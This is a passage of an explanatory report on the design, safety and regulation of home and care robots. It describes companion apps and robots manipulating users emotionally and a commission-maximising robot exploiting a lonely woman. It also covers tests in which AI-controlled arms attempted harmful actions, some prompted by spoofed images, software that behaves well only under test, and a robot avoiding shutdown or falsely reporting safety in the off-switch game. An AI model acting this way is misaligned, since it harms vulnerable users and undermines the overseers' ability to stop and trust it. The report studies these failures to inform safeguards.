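Horstmann and colleagues also varied the robot's manner. Half the participants met a chatty Nao that told jokes and stories about itself, and the rest met a businesslike one. The chatty style had no significant effect on whether participants switched the robot off. People hesitated longest, for about 14 seconds, when a businesslike robot pleaded with them. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect of friendliness, but it suggests that a specific emotional appeal influences people more than general warmth does.

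### What software can do without a body

Recent evidence on AI persuasion is stronger, but it did not involve robots. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A robot running a similar model might be at least as persuasive, since people tend to respond more to a machine in the room. But a robot could also distract people from an argument or irritate them, which the experiment did not test.

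Commercial chatbots already use social pressure to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. These apps simulate a friend or partner, without a robot body. In roughly 40% of 1,200 farewells, the app tried to delay the user, for example by making them feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with adults in the United States, such messages kept people in the conversation for up to 14 times as long as a neutral goodbye did. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment.

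One of the six apps, which was designed for wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so makers can build a friendly machine that doesn't delay goodbyes. The messages also made people more likely to say they would leave the app, which gives a company that wants to keep its customers some reason to avoid them. A companion robot could make leaving even harder by following its owner to the door.

### From personal data to better-aimed influence

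Andriella and colleagues distinguish personalisation from customisation and adaptation. Personalisation fits the robot's behaviour to one particular person, usually using data about her. In customisation, the user changes a setting herself, such as the robot's voice. In adaptation, the robot responds to the situation, for example by speaking more quietly in a quiet room, and doesn't need to know who is there. With personalisation, the user may not know which of her habits the software has recorded or what it has inferred from them.

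A home robot can collect much more than a phone app because it moves between rooms and recognises faces and voices. For *Is it always watching?* (2025), Bell, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 19 Americans about a robot with features typical of current products. About half did not know the term "social robot", and most compared the robot to something familiar, such as a smart speaker or ChatGPT. That comparison could easily lead them to overlook what a moving camera can reveal. Participants worried about what companies might infer from the data. All had used smart-home devices and chatbots, so people with less experience may foresee even fewer risks.

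Even crude personalisation can make a robot more persuasive. Berzuk and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot asked passers-by for help, and people helped it for nearly 30% longer when its script matched their cultural background. But more personal data does not always help much. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested chatbots on almost 77,000 British adults and found that tailoring political arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to their effect. Filling the conversation with information had a far larger effect, although the most persuasive chatbots also made more false claims.

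Selling to a person at home may be different. The chatbots in that study had a few facts about a stranger, whereas a companion robot may have months of recordings, which it can use to choose the right moment as well as the right argument. Knowing when someone is lonely might be more valuable to a seller than knowing their political views, but this is an untested guess.

The effect of this influence depends on the operator's goal. In the earlier care-home example, the supplier used a record of a resident's anxious evenings to sell her a subscription. A robot could use the same record to suggest that she phone her sister. In *Robots can be companions, caregivers, collaborators — and social influencers*, Saunderson (2021) argues that the main danger of persuasive machines is their scale, because one company can control very many of them.

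### A home robot that earns commission

Suppose a 78-year-old woman who lives alone tells her robot that her knees ache. The robot's supplier earns a commission on anything she buys through the robot. A $25 heat pad would suit her and earn the supplier 4%, or $1, while a $180 massager she doesn't need would earn it 15%, or $27. These figures are invented.

If the robot recommends the heat pad, she has a 40% chance of buying it, so the recommendation is worth an average of 40 cents to the supplier. She has only a 10% chance of buying the massager, but recommending it is worth $2.70. Software that maximises commission will therefore recommend the massager, even though she is four times as likely to want the pad. If the data also show that she is twice as likely to buy after an evening when her daughter has not phoned, waiting for such an evening raises the value to $5.40. The software can find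 this pattern by itself, without anyone at the company deciding to exploit a lonely woman.

One way to judge a robot's behaviour is to ask whether it would still have its intended effect on someone who could see exactly how the software chose it.

| What the robot does | Would it still work if she saw how? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists both products when she asks, with prices and commissions | Yes | Help |
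| Suggests the heat pad unasked, because she mentioned her knees | Yes, if she does not mind being overheard | Help, though she should be able to turn it off |
| Recommends the massager because of the commission, and presents this as its best advice | Probably not | Undue influence |
| Waits for an evening when her daughter has not phoned | Probably not | Undue influence |
| Says it will be sad if she does not look after herself | Less well, if she remembers that it cannot be sad | Undue influence |

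The robot's help becomes undue influence in the third row. She can still weigh the reasons it gives her, but the software selected them to serve an interest she hasn't been told about. The tactics in the last two rows are worse because they exploit her loneliness and sympathy. Telling her about the commission would help with the third row, but much less with the last two.

Suspicion gives people some defence against such offers. Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) had either a person or a robot offer people a cookie, or a cookie plus two dollars. Adding money made people less likely to accept, because they suspected a hidden catch, whether the offer came from the person or the robot. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that physical presence always increases a robot's influence. But this defence only works when something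 seems suspicious, and a massager offered at its normal price by a robot that has been reliable for months does not seem too good to be true.

### Why consent and disclosure may fail

Berzuk and colleagues argue that telling people how a robot works and letting them decide often fails to protect them, because people respond socially even to robots they know are machines. Consent protects someone only if she understands the information and can act on it while the robot is talking to her.

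Their best evidence is an experiment in which a robot supervised people doing a tedious task. The participants knew they could stop at any time. Whenever they tried to, the robot urged them to go on, and almost half continued, many after protesting repeatedly. Some thought the robot was broken. Others kept going because they assumed a machine could not respond to an objection, so knowing it was a machine made them more obedient.

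Buyers also tend to consent too early. They accept the terms when they unpack the robot, months before they are attached to it and before updates have changed what it does. They usually have to accept all the terms or give up the robot. Visitors, whose voices the robot also records, may never see the terms, and a child or a person with dementia may not be able to understand them.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, paid human advisers more if the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. When the advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Software has no such feelings, but a company that has printed a warning on a robot's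 box might feel free to exaggerate, and its customers might also discount the advice too little.

Berzuk and colleagues compare social robots to bars. Customers choose to drink, but in Canada, where the team works, the law still gives a bar some responsibility for their safety because it profits from selling something that weakens their judgement. The comparison fits a robot whose company earns more as the owner becomes more attached. It fits less well for a robot that reads out recipes, since most people can still decide for themselves whether to follow them.

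Consent is still useful, since more than half of the participants in the tedious experiment stopped, and some buyers will reject a robot when they read that it earns commission. But it should not be the only protection, especially for the people who depend on the robot most.

### Whether robots need to be warm

The main objection to limiting a robot's social behaviour is that its warmth makes it useful. Lonely people won't talk to a machine that recites disclaimers, and children won't practise with one that bores them. *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* reports a study in which 100 people solved puzzles with different kinds of help. Those who got personalised advice from a robot in the room improved more than those who got it from a video of the robot or from its voice alone. The robot's presence and personalised advice made it a better teacher, though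 the same features make undue influence possible.

The objection holds for presence, personalisation and a friendly manner, but it does not justify every emotional display. A robot tutor does not need to say it will be lonely after the lesson. In the experiment with Nao, people liked the chatty robot better than the businesslike one, but the plea, not the chattiness, changed their decision. Designers could therefore keep jokes and encouragement and leave out expressions of fear, loneliness or hurt that put pressure on the user.

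### Testing the design limits

In 2010 a group of experts brought together by two British research councils drew up five principles of robotics. The fourth is that robots should not exploit vulnerable users through deception and that "their machine nature should be transparent". A robot that looks and sounds like a machine cannot easily pass for a person, which prevents some kinds of fraud. The principle does much less to prevent attachment and obedience, since everyone in the experiments with Nao and the emergency guide knew they were dealing with a robot. People also tend to regard computers as more objective than human advisers, so an obviously mechanical robot could make biased sales advice more convincing.

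Limiting the emotions a robot displays would address some of the problems that transparency does not. A ban on all emotional expression would remove useful signals, such as a restaurant robot's hesitation before taking plates, which gives diners time to react. A better rule would ban displays of need that discourage people from leaving, refusing a purchase or switching the robot off. Under this rule, the robot could not tell the woman with sore knees that it was sad. But the supplier could still choose an evening when she was lonely to have the robot recommend the massager in a neutral voice.

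Engagement targets reward a supplier for the time people spend with its robot. Without these targets, the supplier has less reason to make the robot draw out conversations, but a monthly subscription creates a similar incentive. Software trained on customer ratings might also learn to flatter people or discourage them from leaving, even if nobody sets a target for hours of use. Suppliers could instead aim for outcomes the user chose, such as walking to the shops three times a week. Some lonely people will choose conversation as their goal, which makes it hard for the supplier to tell good service from unhealthy engagement.

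Keeping data on the robot prevents a supplier from combining the records of thousands of homes or selling them, but it would not stop the robot in the woman's living room from using her records against her. Large language models also often need remote servers, so a robot that works entirely offline may understand her less well. The people Bell and colleagues interviewed wanted physical privacy controls and a visible sign that the robot was recording. A physical shutter is more trustworthy than closed eyelids, because a robot can shut its eyes while another camera keeps filming.

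Separating care from sales removes the reason to recommend the massager. A care robot would earn no commission, and anyone who asked it about products would get a list from a service with no stake in the choice. In the example, the supplier earned $2.70 per recommendation. At one a month, an extra fee of about $32 a year would replace that income, or about $65 if the supplier had also been exploiting lonely evenings. Some people could not afford the fee, so public buyers might have to pay it for them. The separation also has to cover the supplier's own products, because a robot that earns no commission can still push a more expensive subscription.

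This is probably the most useful limit on commercial influence, since it changes what the supplier gains instead of relying on a lonely person to resist. It doesn't address unintentional mistakes, but a robot could limit their influence by saying when it is unsure. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people medical questions along with an AI system's answers. When the system said "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The study used text on a screen, though, and the same phrase from a friendly robot might sound modest and make the robot more persuasive.

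Expressing doubt helps only if the robot can tell when it is likely to be wrong. In an emergency, it can also delay people who need to move quickly. Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act with authority, using flashing lights and firm commands, because people often ignore alarms. This advice makes sense when the robot has the right route, but it would make a mistaken robot more dangerous. An evacuation robot should therefore be able to detect when an exit is blocked or when it has lost its position, and immediately tell people to follow the exit signs instead.

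Outsiders cannot easily see whether a supplier keeps to any of these limits. Saunderson proposes that companies answer four questions openly: who sets the robot's purpose, what its objectives are, which methods it can use and what data it can access. A company can give misleading answers, so someone independent has to check them.

An auditor could test the commission example by running the robot's software with a few hundred simulated customers, first with the real commissions and then with equal ones. If the robot recommended the massager to 60% of customers in the first test and 15% in the second, the difference would show how much the commissions had distorted its advice. The auditor could repeat the test with customers who mention that they are lonely, and again late in the evening.

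Software can be written to detect a test and behave well only then, as it was in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which cut their emissions during tests. Auditors would therefore also need to see what robots recommend in real homes, without learning who lives there. Suppliers could give them the product, time of day and commission for each recommendation, and leave out the recordings. The records would also need to include whether anyone had phoned that day, because an auditor would have reason to investigate if a robot recommended expensive products mostly on evenings when nobody had. Even a modest check for manipulation needs some data about people's private lives, so the supplier should ask the household's permission before sharing it.

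## Keeping a robot safe and stoppable

Even a robot that gives honest advice can burn someone, crush a finger or fall onto a resident. Engineers try to prevent such injuries by combining safeguards that work in different ways, so that one may catch what another misses. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares these safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

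### Why one safeguard is not enough

The robot that Rachman and colleagues describe makes 10,000 movements a day. At 99% reliability, 100 of them are errors, and hypothetically two of those could hurt someone.

A safeguard that catches 90% of the dangerous errors leaves one every five days. A second that catches 90% of the rest leaves one every 50 days, and a third leaves one every 500. To get the same result without safeguards, the robot would have to make a thousand times fewer errors, for a success rate of 99.999%. Developers are far from that rate. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that humanoids running the company's newest robot model handled car parts at Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate. Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% to be difficult.

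The calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If two of them use the same camera, a smear on the lens can make both fail. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, points out that failing to detect a pedestrian changes which actions the machine treats as possible. The planning software may then work perfectly and still choose a dangerous route. At least one safeguard should therefore use different sensors or none.

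Nvidia, which makes computers for robots, is working on this kind of redundancy. According to Business Report, its Halos safety system combines the robot's own computers with sensors outside the robot, so one system can override another that has misread the situation. For example, a ceiling camera may detect a resident who is hidden from the robot by a pile of laundry.

### Limits on speed, force and weight

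The simplest safeguard is to make the robot too slow, weak or light to do much damage. A moving arm's energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. An arm with a moving mass of 5 kg carries 2.5 joules at 1 metre per second and about 0.6 joules at half that speed.

Slower robots also stop in a shorter distance. Suppose a robot takes 0.2 seconds to react to a person in its path and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels 86 cm before it stops. At half that speed, it travels 29 cm. A robot can therefore move quickly through an empty corridor if it slows down early enough when someone appears.

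Force limits apply once a robot touches someone. A chess-playing robot in Russia broke a child's finger after grabbing it instead of a piece. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) build arms that sense contact and respond, for example by stopping, and study how much force a person can take without injury. Another robot there, described in TUM's *TOMM*, has 644 touch-sensitive cells on its hands and arms.

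A force limit that is safe for an empty hand may not be safe for a hand that holds something. A robot that pushes someone with 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag, will probably cause no more than discomfort if its palm spreads the force over 10 square centimetres. The same push through a knife point of one square millimetre produces a thousand times the pressure. A 50-newton limit would also prevent the robot from lifting a 60 kg resident, which takes about 590 newtons, so no single force limit suits both lifting and handing over a spoon.

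Developers who record only whether a robot finished its task can miss that it pressed too hard, knocked nearby objects or nearly dropped what it was holding. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines simulated tests of vision-language-action models for this reason. The 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz also measures only whether the task was finished, so it may be a poor measure of how safely the humanoids moved.

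### Protective stops

A protective stop brings a robot to a safe state when a person or a sensor triggers it. In a well-designed system, the button opens a simple electrical circuit that must be closed for the motors to run, so the stop doesn't depend on the main computer. A broken wire in the circuit also stops the robot.

A robot's safe state depends on its task. A floor-cleaning robot can brake and switch off its motors. A robot that is holding a resident halfway between her bed and a chair must use its motors or brakes to keep holding her until someone arrives. In the earlier example of a robot running a bath that is too hot, stopping the robot doesn't turn off the tap. A valve that limits the tap's water temperature would protect the resident better than anything inside the robot, and it would work whoever ran the bath.

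A stop can also fail because nobody uses it. The resident in the bath could not reach the button on the robot's back. She could wear a wireless button, but someone would have to keep it charged, and the robot would have to stop if it lost the signal. People may also hesitate to switch off a robot that appeals to their sympathy. And if a sensor often stops the robot for no reason, busy staff will look for a way to disable the sensor.

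A technology column in Mint describes a humanoid robot that lost its remote connection during a 2026 demonstration in Beijing. It fell on its back and kept jerking its limbs, and staff had to pin it down to switch it off. Engineers should plan how a robot responds to a lost connection, and people should be able to stop it without using that connection or having to restrain it.

Some newer safety stops depend on the AI model itself. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, an earlier Google DeepMind model, halts when a person is close and resumes once the area is clear. This extra safeguard is useful but works only if the model recognises the person.

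### Why cutting the power makes a humanoid fall

A two-legged robot stays upright because its motors keep correcting its balance. If it loses power, its knees and hips give way. Brakes could lock the joints, but a stiff humanoid on small feet topples easily. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor and 12 cm behind the front of its feet, a forward tilt of about 8 degrees will tip it over.

The energy of the fall is the robot's mass times gravity times the height its centre of mass drops. For a 90 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 m:

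90 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 800 joules

A falling humanoid can release as much energy as a 10 kg sack of rice dropped from about 8 metres. That is more than 300 times the energy of a 5 kg arm moving at 1 metre per second, so a humanoid with very gentle arms can still be dangerous. The head lands fastest, hitting the floor at about 26 km/h if a robot 1.8 m tall topples like a pole. The floor and the robot's own body absorb some of the energy, but a frail person underneath could still be badly hurt.

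Robots can also lose power without anyone pressing a button. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that some of Agility's older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually shifted out of position. Software can make falls less likely, but only while the motors have power. Gemini Robotics 2, for example, controls a humanoid's whole body and can adjust its centre of gravity, according to SiliconANGLE.

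Designers can avoid the problem with a wheeled base, which carries the heavy batteries near the floor. If the centre of mass is 0.5 m up and 0.3 m from the edge of the base, the robot has to tilt by about 31 degrees before it tips over. When staff cut the power, the brakes hold the robot in place.

A two-legged robot could instead collapse in a controlled way. It would stay powered for another second or two, bend its knees to lower itself, and then switch off. If it lowers its centre of mass by 0.6 m first, the remaining drop of 0.3 m releases about 265 joules, a third of the energy of the full fall.

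The robot could also be smaller. A humanoid half as tall with the same proportions has an eighth of the mass and falls half as far, so its fall releases a sixteenth of the energy, or about 50 joules. Padding reduces the force further by spreading the impact over a longer distance. Absorbing 50 joules over 5 cm instead of 1 cm reduces the average force from 5,000 newtons to 1,000.

| Design | What happens when the power goes | Main weakness |
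| --- | --- | --- |
| Two legs, 90 kg, no special measures | It falls with about 800 joules | Any power failure can injure someone nearby |
| Wheeled base | It stays standing with its brakes on | It cannot climb stairs, and it may tip on a slope or with a heavy load held high |
| Controlled collapse | It lowers itself first and falls with about 265 joules | It needs working legs, a balance controller and some reserve power |
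| Half-size, padded body | It falls with about 50 joules | It cannot lift a person or reach high shelves |

*HARU*, from KTH, the Swedish university working on a tabletop social robot of the same name, describes soft robotic parts as safer than rigid ones but often less reliable over long use. Padding on a care-home robot would also have to survive daily disinfection.

A wheeled base is the best of these choices for a building with level floors and lifts, and a buyer should ask what legs would add. Legs are easier to justify in a private house with stairs, although a robot that falls on the stairs drops much further than 0.9 m.

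### What developers claim about semantic safety

A robot could keep within its speed and force limits and still hand a toddler a cup of scalding coffee. Semantic safety goes beyond avoiding collisions to cover a robot's ability to recognise danger from the meaning and context of an action. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, tests whether AI models can identify physical risks, such as a box that may be too heavy to lift.

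Semantic safety is harder for a robot than for a chatbot, which can refuse some requests in nearly every situation. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the engineer George Pappas points out that pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The same instruction may be safe or dangerous depending on where the hand is.

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, which it says can detect hazards and steer around them. NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe* reports the company's claim that this raised safe task completion by 33% around obstacles and by 43% around people. These increases are encouraging, but they don't show how often the robot still fails. If it used to complete 60 of 100 tasks safely near people, a 43% rise would bring that to about 86, leaving about 14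 unsafe or unfinished.

The company also released a set of 1,500 prompts designed to get a robot to do something dangerous. According to UA.News, the company reports a safety rate on its own test of 98.8% for a system that uses its Gemini 4 Argon model, compared with 73.5% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. If every prompt counted equally, the newer system would still have failed on about 18 of them.

### What independent tests find

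Robocurve, a company that tests robots, published less reassuring results in September 2026. It is very new and, according to Y Combinator's page *Robocurve*, has a team of two. Its RoboHarm test gave three AI models control of a pair of robot arms and asked for five dangerous actions, 20 times each. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* gives the results from Robocurve's report.

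| Model | Refused for safety reasons | Attempted the action | Completed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 20 of 100 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2 of 100 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 (Ai2) | 0 of 100 | 71 | 6 |

The 97% in the headline is the rate for GPT-6 Astra alone; the rate across the three models was about 83%. MolmoAct2 turns images and instructions directly into movement and cannot refuse in words, so its score of zero is not a fair measure of its safety. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* notes that Robocurve used one fixed wording for each instruction and only five scenes.

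All 20 of Claude Fable 5.1's refusals came on the only task that named a violent act and had a human-like target (a doll). The danger in the other tasks was less obvious. ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* observes that many attempts failed only because the robot was clumsy. This protection will disappear as robots become more skilful.

Even 20 refusals out of 20 are weak evidence of safety. A model that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 20 trials. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers would need about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure, and few robot tests come near that number.

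In November, Robocurve published RoboSpoof, a second experiment with five models and 300 trials under each of three conditions. ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reports that the models attempted the harmful action in 27% of trials with normal camera images. When the researchers interfered with the images, the rate rose to 88% in one condition and 97% in the other. The 27% is not directly comparable with the RoboHarm figures because the two experiments used different sets of models. The increase within RoboSpoof is more informative, and suggests that a model's refusals depend heavily on clear images, which a robot in a steamy bathroom may not have.

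Robocurve published both tests before Google announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, so the results do not contradict Google's claims. An independent test of the new model would be much more useful than another score from Google.

Models also make dangerous mistakes in response to harmless requests. *Safety-Critical AI for Robotics* describes a simulated fire drill in which language models sent a robot to a server room instead of the emergency exit. People might well follow the robot, as volunteers followed one in the Georgia Tech experiment.

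One proposed remedy is a guard, a separate AI model that watches the robot's camera images and intervenes when something looks dangerous. Panpatil, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 1,200 video scenarios to test such guards in *EgoSafetyBench*. They emphasise that a guard must also leave harmless activity alone, even when it looks alarming.

False alarms matter so much because dangerous movements are rare. Suppose a guard catches 95% of dangerous movements and wrongly stops 2% of harmless ones. For the robot with 10,000 movements a day, two of them dangerous, the guard would catch an average of 1.9 dangerous movements a day and stop the robot needlessly about 200 times. Around 99% of its stops would be mistakes, and the staff would soon ignore the guard or turn it off. To cut false alarms to two a day, it would have to wrongly stop only one in 5,000 harmless movements.

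### Remote supervision and its privacy cost

When a robot is unsure, it can ask a remote operator to take over. Teleoperation is useful for decisions that can wait a few seconds, such as whether a pill on the floor belongs to the resident or should go in the bin. It also gives the maker examples of situations that the robot's software can't yet handle.

Remote operators cannot do much about sudden dangers. If the video arrives half a second late, a robot moving at 1 metre per second has travelled 50 cm before the operator sees what happened, and more before she can respond. The connection may also fail during an emergency. A robot therefore needs to be able to respond safely on its own while it waits for help.

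Supervision also takes a lot of labour. If the operator needed two minutes for each of the robot's 100 daily errors, she would spend 3 hours and 20 minutes a day on one robot. At 99.9% reliability she would spend 20 minutes, and could look after many robots, though two might need her at once. She cannot watch them all continuously, so she depends on them to ask for help, and a robot that doesn't recognise a danger won't ask. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic test checks whether a model asks a person for help when it should, according to The Next Web.

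A remote operator watching through the robot's camera may see a resident undressed, the medicines beside her bed, or the visitors in her room. The intrusion is worst in the bathroom, where the danger of an accident also makes help most valuable. In a care home, the robot could call staff in the building first and connect to an outside operator only when no staff are available. A light or sound would tell the resident that someone is watching, and the system would delete the video afterwards unless there had been an accident.

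The software could also show the operator outlines of people and furniture instead of the full picture. Outlines would be enough to steer around a chair, but they might hide the steam from a cup. A resident who has fallen may be unable to give permission, so it is better to ask her in advance who may look, in which rooms and in what kind of emergency. Someone who refuses remote viewing should still get a robot, but it should do fewer of the tasks that might require remote viewing.

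### Secure updates

A software update can fix a dangerous fault overnight, but it can also introduce one. Before installing any software, a robot should check its digital signature to confirm that it came from the maker and hasn't been altered. Robots should install updates only when parked, and keep the old version in case the new one fails. The maker can update a few robots first and watch for problems before updating the rest, so that a bad update doesn't affect every robot it has sold.

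Signed software can still be unsafe, because the maker may sign a faulty version or someone may steal the signing key. An update to the AI model can also change the robot's behaviour in situations it handled well before, so old test results may no longer apply. The maker should repeat the safety tests before each such update, but the expense gives it a reason to update less often.

Tests before release still miss some problems. Understanding Robots describes a walking robot from Fauna Robotics that walked well on nearly every surface but tripped on an unusually rough carpet. The company then bought many carpets for testing.

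Researchers have paid less attention to software security than to collisions and falls. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety. In a home robot, physical safety also depends on software security, because anyone who can change the robot's software may be able to change its speed limit.

### Stops that do not depend on the model

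People can circumvent safeguards built into an AI model, and in 2026 AI agents exceeded the scope their developers had authorised. A protective stop therefore has to work even when the model is mistaken, compromised or offline. It should work without an internet connection, the model should not be able to disable or delay it, and a routine software update should not be able to change it.

King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* also argues that language models should not be the only system controlling a robot, and calls for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. Its tests used older models, but Robocurve's results suggest that the advice still holds.

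The Mint column calls for a hardware switch that cuts power to movement. That works for a robot on wheels, but it makes a two-legged robot take the 800-joule fall. A controlled collapse needs software to keep the robot balanced on its way down. The stop button could start a small, separate controller, with its own balance sensors and reserve power, used only to lower the robot. A simple timer would cut the power after, say, two seconds, whether or not the robot was down. If the controller failed, the robot would still fall, but it could not keep moving.

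This separation fits current technology fairly well. Anthropic found that frontier AI models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, and that they cannot control humanoids without another, pretrained controller. The general model therefore already sits above a system that handles balance. Anthropic also reports real gains in newer models, so designers may later be tempted to merge the two, which would remove a convenient place to put the stop.

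Buyers could test a stop of this kind by pressing the button while the model is partway through a task, again with the network disconnected, and again after the main computer has crashed. The robot should take the same time to stop on every attempt.

### Corrigibility and the off-switch game

A stop button also works only if someone is able and willing to press it. A capable robot with a strong reason to finish its task could interfere with this, for example by staying out of reach or falsely reporting that all is well. A robot whose only goal is to bring water would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even without fearing it, because it couldn't bring water once it was off.

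Corrigibility means that a system accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyses when a robot would have a reason to accept shutdown. In its model, the robot aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot moves first, and it can act straight away without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

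Suppose the proposed action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. The other choices are worth, on average:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- deferring to a perfect overseer, who allows only the good action: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- deferring to an overseer who errs 20% of the time: 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2

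The robot does best to defer to a person, even one who is wrong one time in five, because she knows something about her own wishes that the robot doesn't. It defers without being given a separate rule about obeying the off switch.

The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain that its action is good.

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect overseer | Defer to one who errs 20% of the time |
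| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by deferring to a perfect overseer, since she would approve the action anyway. If the overseer sometimes errs, deferring lowers the robot's expected score by 2 points, because she might stop a good action. In this example, the robot stops deferring once it puts the chance that the action is good above about 89%.

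This is dangerous when the robot is overconfident. If it puts the chance at 95% when the true chance is 60%, it will act without asking. It calculates an average gain of 8.5, but the person actually loses 2 on average. If she had the final say, she could gain 3.2 on average.

Later work relaxed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of robot beliefs and human mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the robot and the person different information. Their best joint strategy can then have the robot sometimes avoid shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational and the robot wants exactly what she wants. For example, the robot may have detected a gas leak that she doesn't know about.

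The game gives designers a good reason to build robots that remain uncertain about what people want, but it is less useful as a guarantee of safety. Robots that run on foundation models don't usually calculate the value of each choice as the robot in the game does, and nobody knows how to make them reliably estimate how uncertain they are about a person's wishes. A robot that has learned a lot about someone may also conclude that it has nothing more to learn from that person's objections.

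The overseer in a care home may have dementia and be wrong more than 20% of the time. In the example, deferring to her becomes worse than switching off once she is wrong more than about 43% of the time. But a robot that judges whose "stop" to obey can misjudge a lucid resident. It is safer for the robot to stop for anyone and then call a member of staff, who can decide whether it should continue. This will delay some useful actions, and the rule needs exceptions for when stopping is itself dangerous, such as when the robot is holding someone up.

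### Why Asimov's laws are not a specification

Isaac Asimov first stated his three laws of robotics together in a 1942 short story. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a person or, through inaction, let a person come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey people unless that would break the First. Under the Third, it must protect itself unless that would break either of the other two.

An engineer can build and test an arm that stops within 0.2 seconds of touching someone. She can't test whether a robot obeys Asimov's First Law in the same way, because the law doesn't define harm or set an acceptable level of risk. Helping a frail woman out of her chair may lead to a fall, while leaving her there weakens her legs. A robot that had to prevent all harm could do neither, and it might also override her own choices, such as drinking wine.

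*On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) reports that adding only the First Law to an AI model's instructions reduced harmful behaviour but also blocked useful tasks that require force. Care work includes many such tasks, from opening a tight jar to helping someone stand.

The ranking of the laws also makes an off switch unreliable. Obedience comes after preventing harm to people, so a robot that predicts someone will be harmed without its help must disobey a shutdown command, even if the prediction is wrong.

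## What laws and standards require of robots

Suppose a Chinese company builds a humanoid robot for older people who live at home. The robot fetches things, helps its owner out of her chair and chats with her in the evening. An American company supplies the robot's AI model, another firm employs the remote operators who take over when it gets stuck, and local dealers sell it. The manufacturer wants customers in the European Union, the United States and China.

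Neither the EU, the United States nor China has a single law for home robots, so a company has to work out which general rules apply. The EU checks products mostly before they go on sale. The United States mostly leaves safety to lawsuits after an injury, although since July 2026 it has kept out most new foreign-made models. China's newest rules cover conversation.

### Design: a machine or a household appliance

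A company that sells machinery in the EU must assess its hazards, reduce them, and attach a CE mark to declare that the product meets EU requirements. A 2006 directive sets those requirements until 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that machines that reach the market before then must meet the old directive.

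The new regulation may not cover a home robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU laws on electrical or radio equipment already apply to them, as they do to a robot vacuum cleaner. A humanoid that pulls a person out of a chair seems more likely to count as a machine than as an appliance. But a company that sold the same humanoid only for laundry and dishes could argue that it is an appliance.

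Even for machinery, most companies can do the assessment themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to protect people. If a robot's protective stop is a simple electrical circuit and its AI model performs no safety function, no outsider has to check the robot. A safety model that stops learning before the robot is sold may also not need an outside check, though the wording is open to dispute.

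This gives companies a reason to keep safety functions out of the AI model, which is good engineering anyway. But it also means no outside party is required to check whether the model would make a robot pour hot water onto someone's hand.

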